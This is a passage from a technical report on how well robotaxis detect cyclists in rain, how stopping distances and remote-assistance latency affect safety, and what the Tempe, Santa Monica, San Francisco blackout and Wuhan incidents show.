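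Waymo's world model, a neural network that generates driving scenes, could create many versions of a cyclist crossing in a cloudburst, varying the bicycle and the approach. Whether training on these scenes reduces misses depends on how closely the simulated sensor readings match real ones, which is already hard to establish for artificial rain. The same test applies here, comparing miss rates on real cyclists in real rain with and without the generated scenes in training.

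#### Class-free obstacle detection

A car can avoid hitting an object without identifying it. Class-free obstacle detection looks for anything solid that sticks up from the road, for example by finding the road surface in the lidar scan and grouping the points above it. It can detect a cargo bike even if the training data included no cargo bikes.

Researchers can test this directly by keeping some objects out of training. Huang and colleagues describe LostAndFound, an image dataset for detecting small obstacles on the road. Its test set includes nine objects that do not appear in the training data. Performance on such objects is a better guide to how the software will handle the unexpected than performance on familiar cars.

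The method doesn't identify an obstacle's type. An unknown obstacle might be a parked trailer or a cyclist about to swerve, so the planner has to leave more room or wait until the tracker has measured its movement. Heavy rain also impairs the method because, although it doesn't depend on training data, it still needs enough lidar points from the cyclist. It also can't use a learned cyclist shape to help rule out a dense patch of spray. If engineers make it sensitive enough to detect a few faint points, the car may brake for spray.

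Class-free detection therefore works best as a second check alongside an ordinary detector.

### What company data might contain

Robotaxi companies train on private data that can be far larger than any public dataset. Li and colleagues report that the Waymo dataset in their study has 169,000 hours of driving from more than ten US cities, with 6 billion lidar frames and 431 billion boxes. If cyclists made up about 0.55% of those boxes, as in the Waymo Open Dataset, there would be more than two billion cyclist boxes. This is a rough guess, but it makes a shortage of ordinary cyclists in Waymo's data unlikely.

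Performance improved with more data, but by smaller and smaller amounts, which Li and colleagues attribute to the quality of the automatic labels and to repetition in the driving data. Another thousand hours of normal traffic would mostly repeat situations already in the data, and might not include rare cyclists, such as one wearing a cape.

Li and colleagues say the data include adverse weather, but they don't break the data down by rain rate, give the number of cyclists, or say how Waymo labels a person pushing a bicycle. To judge whether the company has closed the gaps, an outsider would need those details, the miss rate for cyclists at each rain rate, and the number of different cyclists each miss rate is based on. The public datasets can show how such gaps cause misses, but not how many gaps remain in a particular robotaxi's training data.

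## The time between first detection and braking

Even a well-trained detector helps only if it finds a cyclist early enough for the car to stop. Until the brakes take effect, the car keeps travelling at the same speed. At 40 mph (64 km/h), it covers about 1.8 metres every tenth of a second.

### The time budget

Suppose a car's lidar scans the road ten times a second and its tracker needs three detections in a row. The table adds up the delay in milliseconds (ms) from the moment a cyclist comes into view. The last three times are assumptions, not measurements from a robotaxi.

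| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first scan to reach her | 50 ms | Average at ten scans per second |
| Two more scans to confirm the track | 200 ms | Three detections in a row |
| Detection on the third scan | 50 ms | Assumption |
| Prediction and planning | 50 ms | Assumption |
| Build-up of braking force | 150 ms | Assumption |
| Total | 500 ms | |

Confirming the track takes the most time of any step between first detection and braking. A camera that records 30 frames per second could supply the two extra frames needed for confirmation in 67 ms, although rain can interrupt the sequence of detections.

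Computing could easily take longer than the table assumes. The unoptimised DinoRADE detector, for example, took 190 ms per frame, which would bring the total to 640 ms and add 2.5 metres to the distance travelled at 40 mph. Zoox's path predictor updated its output every 100 ms, so a new detection might also wait up to that long for the next update.

Braking force builds up gradually, and software may slow the build-up by limiting jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes. Uber's test cars had a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ in 2018, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Under that limit, a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which cuts that time to 0.35 seconds and shortens the stop from 40 mph by about nine metres.

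### Stopping distance on dry and wet roads

The distance a car needs to stop is:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the car's speed, t is the response time and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the second is the braking distance. At 40 mph, with a response time of 0.5 seconds:

- Dry road, 7 m/s²: 9 + 23 = 32 metres
- Wet road, 4 m/s²: 9 + 40 = 49 metres

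Both deceleration rates are assumptions. The dry figure matches the maximum that Uber allowed its software to use and is conservative for a good road. Police in Tempe calculated that Uber's car could average 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on the dry street where it crashed. At that rate, the car would stop from 40 mph in 27 metres.

The figure for wet roads has weaker support. Vassilev and colleagues calculated that a car travelling at 48 km/h would stop in about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on a slippery wet road. If the response time was the same in both cases, deceleration on the wet road was below 3.5 m/s². With braking that weak, a car travelling at 40 mph would need at least 55 metres to stop. Good tyres on well-drained asphalt may allow more than 4 m/s², so 49 metres is a rough middle value.

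Slowing down helps a great deal because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 mph on the wet road, the car stops in 29 metres, slightly less than it needs at 40 mph on the dry road.

### What late detection costs

Suppose an object is standing in the lane 50 metres ahead when it comes into view, and the car is travelling at 40 mph. Each scan that fails to detect it delays braking by a tenth of a second:

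| Scans lost | Extra distance before braking | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | Stops 18 m short | Stops 1 m short |
| 1 | 1.8 m | Stops 16 m short | Hits at 9 km/h |
| 3 | 5.4 m | Stops 13 m short | Hits at 21 km/h |
| 5 | 8.9 m | Stops 9 m short | Hits at 29 km/h |
| 10 | 17.9 m | Stops just short | Hits at 42 km/h |

The car can lose a full second of detections on the dry road and still stop, but on the wet road a single lost scan causes a collision. The first few lost metres raise the impact speed especially sharply because a braking car loses much of its speed near the end of the stop.

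The car needs less distance to avoid hitting a cyclist riding ahead in the same direction, since it only has to slow to her speed. If she rides at 18 km/h, the car needs 18 metres on the dry road and 27 on the wet one. But in the earlier lidar example, an older Velodyne detected a soaked dark jacket at only 25 metres in 50 mm/h of rain. At that range, the car would hit her while moving about 15 km/h faster than she is, or about 25 km/h faster if it also lost three scans.

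### Tempe, March 2018

Early detection doesn't guarantee early braking. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The night was dry and the street lights were on, so rain had not degraded the sensors. The software was an early test system, and Uber relied on a safety driver to take over in an emergency.

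The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. By the formula, a car at 45 mph needs about 39 metres to stop on a dry road, so there was more than enough room to brake.

#### How the software predicted paths

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it usually expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Three rules made this method unreliable for the woman in Tempe:

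- When an object's classification changed, the software discarded its tracking history.
- It gave objects classified as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary.
- It gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it continually classified her as a pedestrian.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian at all. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's own data:

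| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, by radar | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other, by lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
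| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency begins, with braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |

The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to make a prediction, it predicted that she would travel alongside the car instead of into its lane.

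At 45 mph, a car with the assumed half-second response must recognise the danger about two seconds before impact to stop in time on a dry road. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have been early enough. On a wet road, braking at 4 m/s², the same car would need about three seconds.

The software detected the person but misjudged them. Training datasets also differ in how they label someone pushing a bicycle, but the NTSB's account suggests that the problem was mainly how the software handled uncertain classifications. Rain makes detections less stable, so software that discards tracking history in this way would probably make such errors more often in heavy rain.

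#### Suppressed braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. When an emergency began, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the driver at the start of that second. Uber added the pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

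After the pause, the car braked if braking within the limits could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it only sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake fully just to reduce the force of an impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the collision. The car had already slowed slightly for a planned right turn, and it hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the impact point when the emergency began. If it had braked at once under Uber's original jerk limit, it would still have been travelling at about 35 mph on impact. Under the later limit of 20 m/s³, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Removing the pause would therefore have achieved little unless the braking force also built up faster.

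Slowing the car could also have given the woman time to walk clear. Volvo simulated its automatic emergency braking in 20 variations of her movement, assuming ideal sensors. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided a collision in 17 variations. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 mph. Uber had set up the car to switch Volvo's system off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies.

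#### The safety driver

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening looking down towards the phone.

When police repeated the drive under the same lighting, an officer at the wheel could see a person with a bicycle from 194 metres away, so darkness doesn't explain why the safety driver reacted so late. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It gave her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of drivers as contributing factors. Several months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test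 cars from two people to one.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes and to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second pause and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new software identified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original impact time. This shows the changes address this crash, but it is weak evidence for other situations because the engineers already knew the details of the crash they were simulating.

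### Santa Monica, January 2026

A Waymo robotaxi with nobody on board had much less time to react before it struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the crash happened in daylight, in clear weather and on a dry road.

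The robotaxi was travelling north at 17 mph past a queue of five vehicles facing the other way. The girl got out of the last vehicle, moved towards its front and ran into the road behind a large SUV. The robotaxi braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had already crossed most of the car's width. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistance worker contacted the emergency services after the collision but had no part in the braking.

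Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car then slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB has examined video from the car and from a school camera, but its preliminary account does not give a detection time or an impact speed.

If Waymo is right, the car had too little distance left to stop, even though its software neither missed nor misjudged the girl. Braking at 7 m/s², the car would need 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. In heavy rain, braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road, it would slow only to about 12 mph over the same distance. Two lost scans would raise the impact speed to about 14 mph.

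#### The comparison with a human driver

Waymo also claims that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to its "peer-reviewed model". The company did not name the model in that statement or publish its calculation. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) identifies the model as the predecessor of ReD, which Waymo introduced in June 2026.

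That predecessor, NIEON ("Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict"), models when an alert driver would react to a threat. Waymo (2022) introduced its method for analysing response times in a peer-reviewed paper, but peer review doesn't verify the inputs Waymo used for this crash.

The comparison is sensitive to response time. By the stopping-distance formula, braking at 7 m/s² from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres, while braking to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in about 0.3 seconds. If the human brakes as hard as the car, Waymo's result requires the human to start braking about 0.3 seconds later, which is plausible for an attentive person.

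A bigger problem is that NIEON uses the car's speed and position at the start of the conflict, so the simulated human also drives past the queue at 17 mph. A careful driver might have slowed down beforehand because of the school and the stopped vehicles.

If Waymo's speeds are right, a car travelling at 15 mph instead of 17, with the same response time and braking, would have stopped before reaching the girl. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount with every metre. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of only 15² = 225.

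ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict, according to Waymo (2026). That makes it better suited to this question than NIEON, but Waymo's introduction of the model includes no result for Santa Monica.

#### The open investigations

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened its own investigation five days after the crash. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough in those conditions, whether it kept to speed limits and how it responded after the impact.

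The collision happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15-mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. The published figures don't settle this. If the car took half a second to respond, it would have been about five metres past the 15-mph zone when the girl came into view. It could have accelerated from 15 to 17 mph over that distance at an ordinary rate of about 1.3 m/s².

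The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary account on 3 March 2026. Both federal investigations were still open in June, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans*. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentions the NHTSA investigation but gives no outcome.

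## What a robotaxi needs a network for, and what happens without it

A robotaxi's own computers handle anything that must happen within a second or two, as they did in the Santa Monica collision. The network carries information that can usually wait longer.

### What crosses the network

| Message | Purpose | Effect of a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Request for remote advice, and the answer | Resolves a situation the software is unsure about | The car may wait, sometimes in a traffic lane |
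| Map change | Marks a closed road or a new layout | The car has to detect the change with its own sensors |
| Weather or outage alert | Describes conditions across a whole area | The car may drive towards a flooded street, or request advice at every dark traffic light |
| Fleet command | Sends cars to the kerb or back to the depot | The cars stay on the street |

Emergency braking doesn't depend on any of these messages. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff, and all seven said the vehicle does the ordinary driving itself. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's self-driving lorries should stay safe even if no remote worker answers. Waymo's letter lists braking and evasive action among the tasks the car handles itself.

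Two of the companies can also move a car remotely. Tesla's staff can take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

### How long an answer takes

Median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds (ms) between Waymo's cars and its US centres, and 250 ms between the cars and its staff abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A question and its answer therefore spend 300 ms in transit when a US centre responds, and a car at 40 mph travels 5.4 metres in that time. When staff abroad respond, the figures are 500 ms and 8.9 metres.

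The human response takes much longer. Waymo told Markey that the average time from request to answer, including transit, is "a matter of seconds". In five seconds, a car at 40 mph travels 89 metres, nearly twice the 49 metres it needs to stop on a wet road. Motional told Markey that its cars usually receive advice while stopped or moving very slowly.

Some companies gave Senator Edward J. Markey's staff more latency figures after sending their letters. The table combines the letters with his office's report on the replies, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. A dash marks information that neither source includes.

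| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case | What the vehicle does if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – | Moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | Comes to a "safe state" |
| Tesla | – | – | – |
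| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | – | Drives on until it finds a place to pull over |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | Can drive on or pull over without help |

Markey's office considers this variation a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard defines a dangerous latency for remote advice. The 300 ms figure is therefore most relevant to Tesla, which allows remote driving and gave no latency figure. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 ms.

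Waymo and the senator's office also disagree about how much distance matters for staff in the Philippines. Waymo argues that it matters much less than the route through the network, since its two US centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The office points to the extra 100 ms of latency for staff abroad. Light takes roughly 55 ms to travel 11,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so distance probably explains a good part of the difference. But an extra 100 ms hardly matters when the whole exchange takes several seconds.

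A more serious problem is that advice can be out of date when it arrives. A remote agent may suggest a path around a parked van just before a cyclist enters that path. Waymo cites a recorded case in which its car delayed following a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter it. This safeguard relies on perception, so it fails if rain keeps the car from detecting the cyclist.

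### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, that a school bus had no active signals. The car then illegally passed the bus while its stop sign was extended. Markey's office, citing an NTSB investigation, argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

The office also asks whether high latency or the lack of a US driving licence contributed, but presents no evidence for either. Latency seems an unlikely cause, because a school bus normally keeps its signals on the whole time children are boarding. An image half a second old would probably show the same signals.

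Unlike the late help described earlier in this report, the agent's answer came in time but was wrong. Waymo's agents advise only on request, so the software had presumably detected the bus but had low confidence in its reading of the signals. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors, but a wrong answer about a signal is harder to reject because the car requests it when its own reading is doubtful.

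### The San Francisco blackout

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, a rainy Saturday, left many robotaxis needing remote assistance at once. It affected about 130,000 customers, according to Mass Transit's *Holiday S.F. power outage disrupts trains, leaves Waymos stalled on darkened streets* (2025). The fire department named a substation fire, not the rain, as a contributing factor.

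Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes they also request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company set up these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The company said they crossed dark junctions without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

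Residents' complaints suggest that the trouble started earlier and lasted longer. The city's non-emergency line received its first call about a stalled Waymo at around 2:30 pm, according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025). It received 20 more between 4:30 pm and shortly after 10 pm, four hours after the suspension.

#### Stoppages and waiting times

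The commission defines a "stoppage event" as a car standing for at least 120 seconds and being unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo recorded 1,593 of these in the affected area, which adds up to at least 53 hours of standing time. Not all of them involved dark traffic lights. Waymo notes that the total may include cars delayed by congestion or another stationary vehicle, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help.

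In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

Waymo has not published the waiting times. The filing describes them only as "longer than typical", and at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic. City officials said they had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, including an ambulance that was delayed by 40 minutes. Axios' *Waymo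 stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had told the commission in January that its cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

The cars' perception seems to have worked fairly well. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every stoppage happened at a dark signal, there was fewer than one stoppage for every four crossings. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

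That description somewhat understates the software's role, because Waymo had designed it to wait. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car may not qualify as Level 4, the category for cars that need no human fallback within their operating conditions, if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. He wants the SAE standard to set a minimum level of safety for the minimal risk condition. Under such a rule, waiting in a junction until somebody answers might not count as a safe stop.

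#### How a backlog forms

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for about 3,000 cars. Apart from the 70 agents, the numbers in this example are assumptions.

Suppose each answer takes one minute of an agent's time, so 70 agents can answer 70 requests a minute. On a normal evening the fleet sends 40 requests a minute, and nearly every car gets an agent at once. A blackout then adds 50 requests a minute, for a total of 90. After t minutes:

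requests waiting = (90 − 70) × t = 20t

wait for the next request = 20t / 70 minutes

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for the next request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1.4 minutes |
| 7 | 140 | 2.0 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 2.9 minutes |
| 20 | 400 | 5.7 minutes |

Demand is only 29% above capacity, but after seven minutes each new request has a two-minute wait, long enough for the commission to count it as a stoppage. If the extra requests end after 20 minutes, the agents need another 13 minutes to clear the backlog, because the normal 40 requests a minute keep arriving.

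A real backlog would eventually stop growing, since only a limited number of cars can be waiting at once. In other ways, the example understates the backlog. The 70 agents also serve other cities, and Waymo gives each request only to an agent with the right certification. Stopped cars can also cause new requests by blocking the cars behind them.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the images were blocking others. If car A is blocking car B, answering B doesn't help until A has moved, but a first-come, first-served queue may still put B first. He suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone.

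Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers, which would shorten a queue considerably. According to the filing, however, cars at dark traffic lights wait for the agent. Both statements can be true if they refer to different kinds of request, but the cars could not carry on alone at the dark lights, where the city most needed them to.

#### Whether the mobile network contributed

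The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and several experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with remote staff. A Waymo spokesperson partly confirmed this two days after the blackout, in an email that Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell quote, blaming delayed confirmations on the scale of the power cut and its "impact on local connectivity".

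Waymo's later explanations, in its blog post, its answer to the commission about the blackout and its reported testimony in March, attribute the delays to the surge in requests and don't mention mobile-network problems. Those problems probably delayed some answers, but Waymo has published nothing that shows how many. The evidence that the backlog was the main cause is much stronger.

To a bystander, a car with no signal looks the same as a car waiting for an agent to answer its request. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know when each request left the car, reached the centre and was answered. The two problems need different fixes, because extra agents can't help a car that has no connection, and a second mobile network can't shorten a queue of unanswered requests.

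#### Waymo's changes

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in remote-assistance requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

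This should shorten the queue, and in the example above it would remove the backlog. But the blackout marker also travels over the network, so it has to reach the car before the local mobile masts lose power. After that, the car can neither receive the marker nor request advice. A time limit stored in the car would work without a connection. When it ran out, the car would treat the junction as a four-way stop or pull over.

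### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, a city in central China. Emergency calls began around 9 pm. A traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected. EVMagz reported that some had stopped on elevated highways. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that some passengers waited for hours, but police reported no injuries.

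Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", which could mean a fault in the cars, in Baidu's data centres or in the link between them. They called this an initial finding and said the investigation was continuing, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

The reports of a lost link to the cloud come from less reliable sources. Apollo Go's customer service told local media that network abnormalities had caused the problem, according to EVMagz, but a representative who spoke to City News Service said they knew of no widespread fault. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites industry analysts who suggest that either a communication problem or a software flaw triggered a "safe stop". A lost link is plausible because it could stop many cars at about the same time,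 but so could a faulty software update or fleet command.

Fortune (2026) says the closest parallel is probably the San Francisco blackout. Both events left robotaxis stopped in traffic. Most of Waymo's cars later drove on by themselves, but police in Wuhan described cars that could not move. If the analysts are right about the safe stop, its designers apparently planned for one car with a fault. One stopped car on an elevated highway is a hazard that other drivers can usually get around, but a hundred stopped across a city can also block the tow trucks.

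China responded by suspending new licences for Level 4 vehicles and requiring local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also stopped self-driving companies, including Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, from expanding or starting new test projects. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* also reports the halt to new licences.

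A draft Chinese standard would require a car to handle a communication failure safely on its own. If stopping in its own lane counts as safe, the obstruction seen in Wuhan could happen again. Requiring the car to leave traffic before stopping would prevent most of it. The rule would also need to cover delayed responses, because many cars in San Francisco may have had a working connection but no agent free to respond.

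### Rain and mobile signals

Rain in the air barely weakens an ordinary mobile signal. Many networks use frequencies around 2 gigahertz, where the wavelength is about 15 centimetres, far larger than any raindrop. The International Telecommunication Union's rain formula gives a loss of about 0.006 decibels per kilometre when rain falls at 50 mm/h. Over two kilometres, the signal loses roughly 0.3% of its power.

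The loss grows quickly with frequency. Some 5G networks use 28 gigahertz, where the same rain weakens the signal by about 9 decibels per kilometre. A car 300 metres from the mast would lose nearly half its signal power. That can slow the connection, but a phone or car can normally fall back on lower frequencies.

Rain can disrupt a mast's link to the rest of the network more than a car's link to the mast. Some masts connect to the network by a narrow radio beam at around 80 gigahertz. In rain of 50 mm/h, the beam loses about 19 decibels per kilometre, as does car radar, which uses a similar frequency. After two kilometres, less than a thousandth of the beam's power is left. Engineers allow for some of this loss and can reduce the data rate in bad weather. If the beam still fails, every car that relies on the mast may lose its connection, even though its signal from the mast looks strong.

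For a robotaxi in a city, a storm's indirect effects probably matter more than its direct ones. Wind and flooding can cut power to phone masts, whose backup batteries last a limited time. Traffic jams and power cuts lead more people to use their phones, so each user gets a smaller share of the network's capacity. More robotaxis also need remote advice in these conditions, and they have to send camera images over the crowded network to get it.

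### Perception shared between vehicles

A network could also help a car detect hazards. In cooperative perception, vehicles send each other sensor data or features computed from it. If a parked van hides a cyclist from a robotaxi, a car coming the other way may have a clear view of her and could send its data to the robotaxi.

Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, tested this in simulated bad weather, with up to five connected vehicles and a maximum range of 70 metres. They trained the detectors on clear-weather data and used LISA, the lidar rain simulator described earlier, to simulate rain at 12 and 40 mm/h. The table gives average precision in light traffic:

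| Shared sensor data | Clear | Heavy rain (40 mm/h) | Fog | Fog and rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 69.5 | 63.5 | 36.0 | 33.6 |
| Lidar and radar | 74.8 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 63.1 |
| Radar and camera | 64.8 | 63.9 | 65.1 | 65.0 |

Heavy rain alone lowered the lidar detector's score by six points, and fog lowered it by more than 33. Adding radar removed the loss in heavy rain, but the simulation favours radar because Yazgan and colleagues left the radar data unchanged in all weather. They had no validated model of how rain degrades radar data, so the scores leave out losses such as those from a wet radar cover. All three detectors share data between vehicles, so the scores don't show how much sharing adds to what a single car could detect.

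#### Delay

Shared data describe the scene as it was when the other vehicle recorded it. In 200 ms, a cyclist riding at 18 km/h moves one metre. If her box is 1.8 metres long, the old box and the correct one overlap by 29% of their combined area, which would count as a miss under a rule that requires 50% overlap. After 600 ms she has moved three metres, and the boxes no longer overlap. Moving her box forward at her last known speed helps only if she doesn't swerve.

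Yazgan and colleagues tested network delays of up to 600 ms in combined fog and heavy rain. The lidar-radar detector scored highest with no delay but was very sensitive to delay, and the radar-camera detector did better from 200 ms onwards. The researchers suggest that radar's direct speed measurements helped the radar-camera detector place moving objects correctly. A system that scores best with no delay may therefore be a poor choice for a congested network.

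#### Packet loss

A network splits a large message into packets, and some may never arrive. The study did not test packet loss. If a message needs 20 packets and each has an independent 1% chance of being lost, the whole message arrives only 82% of the time. The sender can resend the missing packets, but this adds delay. Real losses also tend to come in bursts, so a car could miss several messages in a row and lose its only view of the hidden cyclist.

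A robotaxi that uses shared perception would therefore still have to drive safely on its own sensors, for example by slowing down beside a van that could be hiding someone. Shared data could warn it earlier, but the absence of a warning isn't evidence that the road is empty. How well the method would work for cyclists is unknown, because Yazgan and colleagues left pedestrians and cyclists to future work.

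## How a robotaxi recognises that conditions are too bad to drive

The planner receives the same empty list of objects whether the road is clear or the sensors failed to detect a cyclist on it.

How far the car can rely on that list depends on the current miss rate. Suppose one stretch of road in a hundred has a cyclist on it, and the software misses 5% of cyclists in dry weather and 60% in heavy rain. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that a cyclist is there despite an empty list is:

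- Dry weather: 0.01 × 0.05 / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99) = 0.05%
- Heavy rain: 0.01 × 0.60 / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99) = 0.6%

The risk is twelve times higher in rain even when the perception system's output is the same, so a robotaxi needs a separate estimate of how well it can currently detect things.

### Checks that run in the car

#### Blocked-sensor tests

A blocked-sensor test checks for water or dirt on the sensor's window. On a camera, it can look for a blurred patch that stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves. On a lidar, a wet window reflects some of each pulse, which produces strong echoes at nearly zero distance.

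The test measures the state of the window, so it can give a good result when the window is clean but the air beyond it is full of spray. It also needs a size threshold. The 4-millimetre drop described earlier spans about 11 degrees and covers 1.6% of an image 100 degrees wide and 60 degrees high. If the software reports a blockage only when more than 10% of the image is covered, it won't report this drop, even though the drop appears more than ten times as wide as a cyclist 40 metres away. A threshold of 1% would catch the drop but would also cause constant blockage reports in ordinary rain.

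#### Disagreement between sensors

The software can compare what the lidar, camera and radar each report, as engineers do when they search fleet logs for rare cases.

On the road, the detectors disagree too often for the car to pull over each time. Even for cars, 25% of the objects in the nuScenes results from Cao and colleagues were found by only one of the two detectors. An alarm would therefore have to respond only to an unusual amount of disagreement. It would also stay off for any bicycle that both detectors missed, because they would not disagree about it. Heavy rain makes such shared misses more likely by degrading all the sensors together.

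#### Uncertainty estimates

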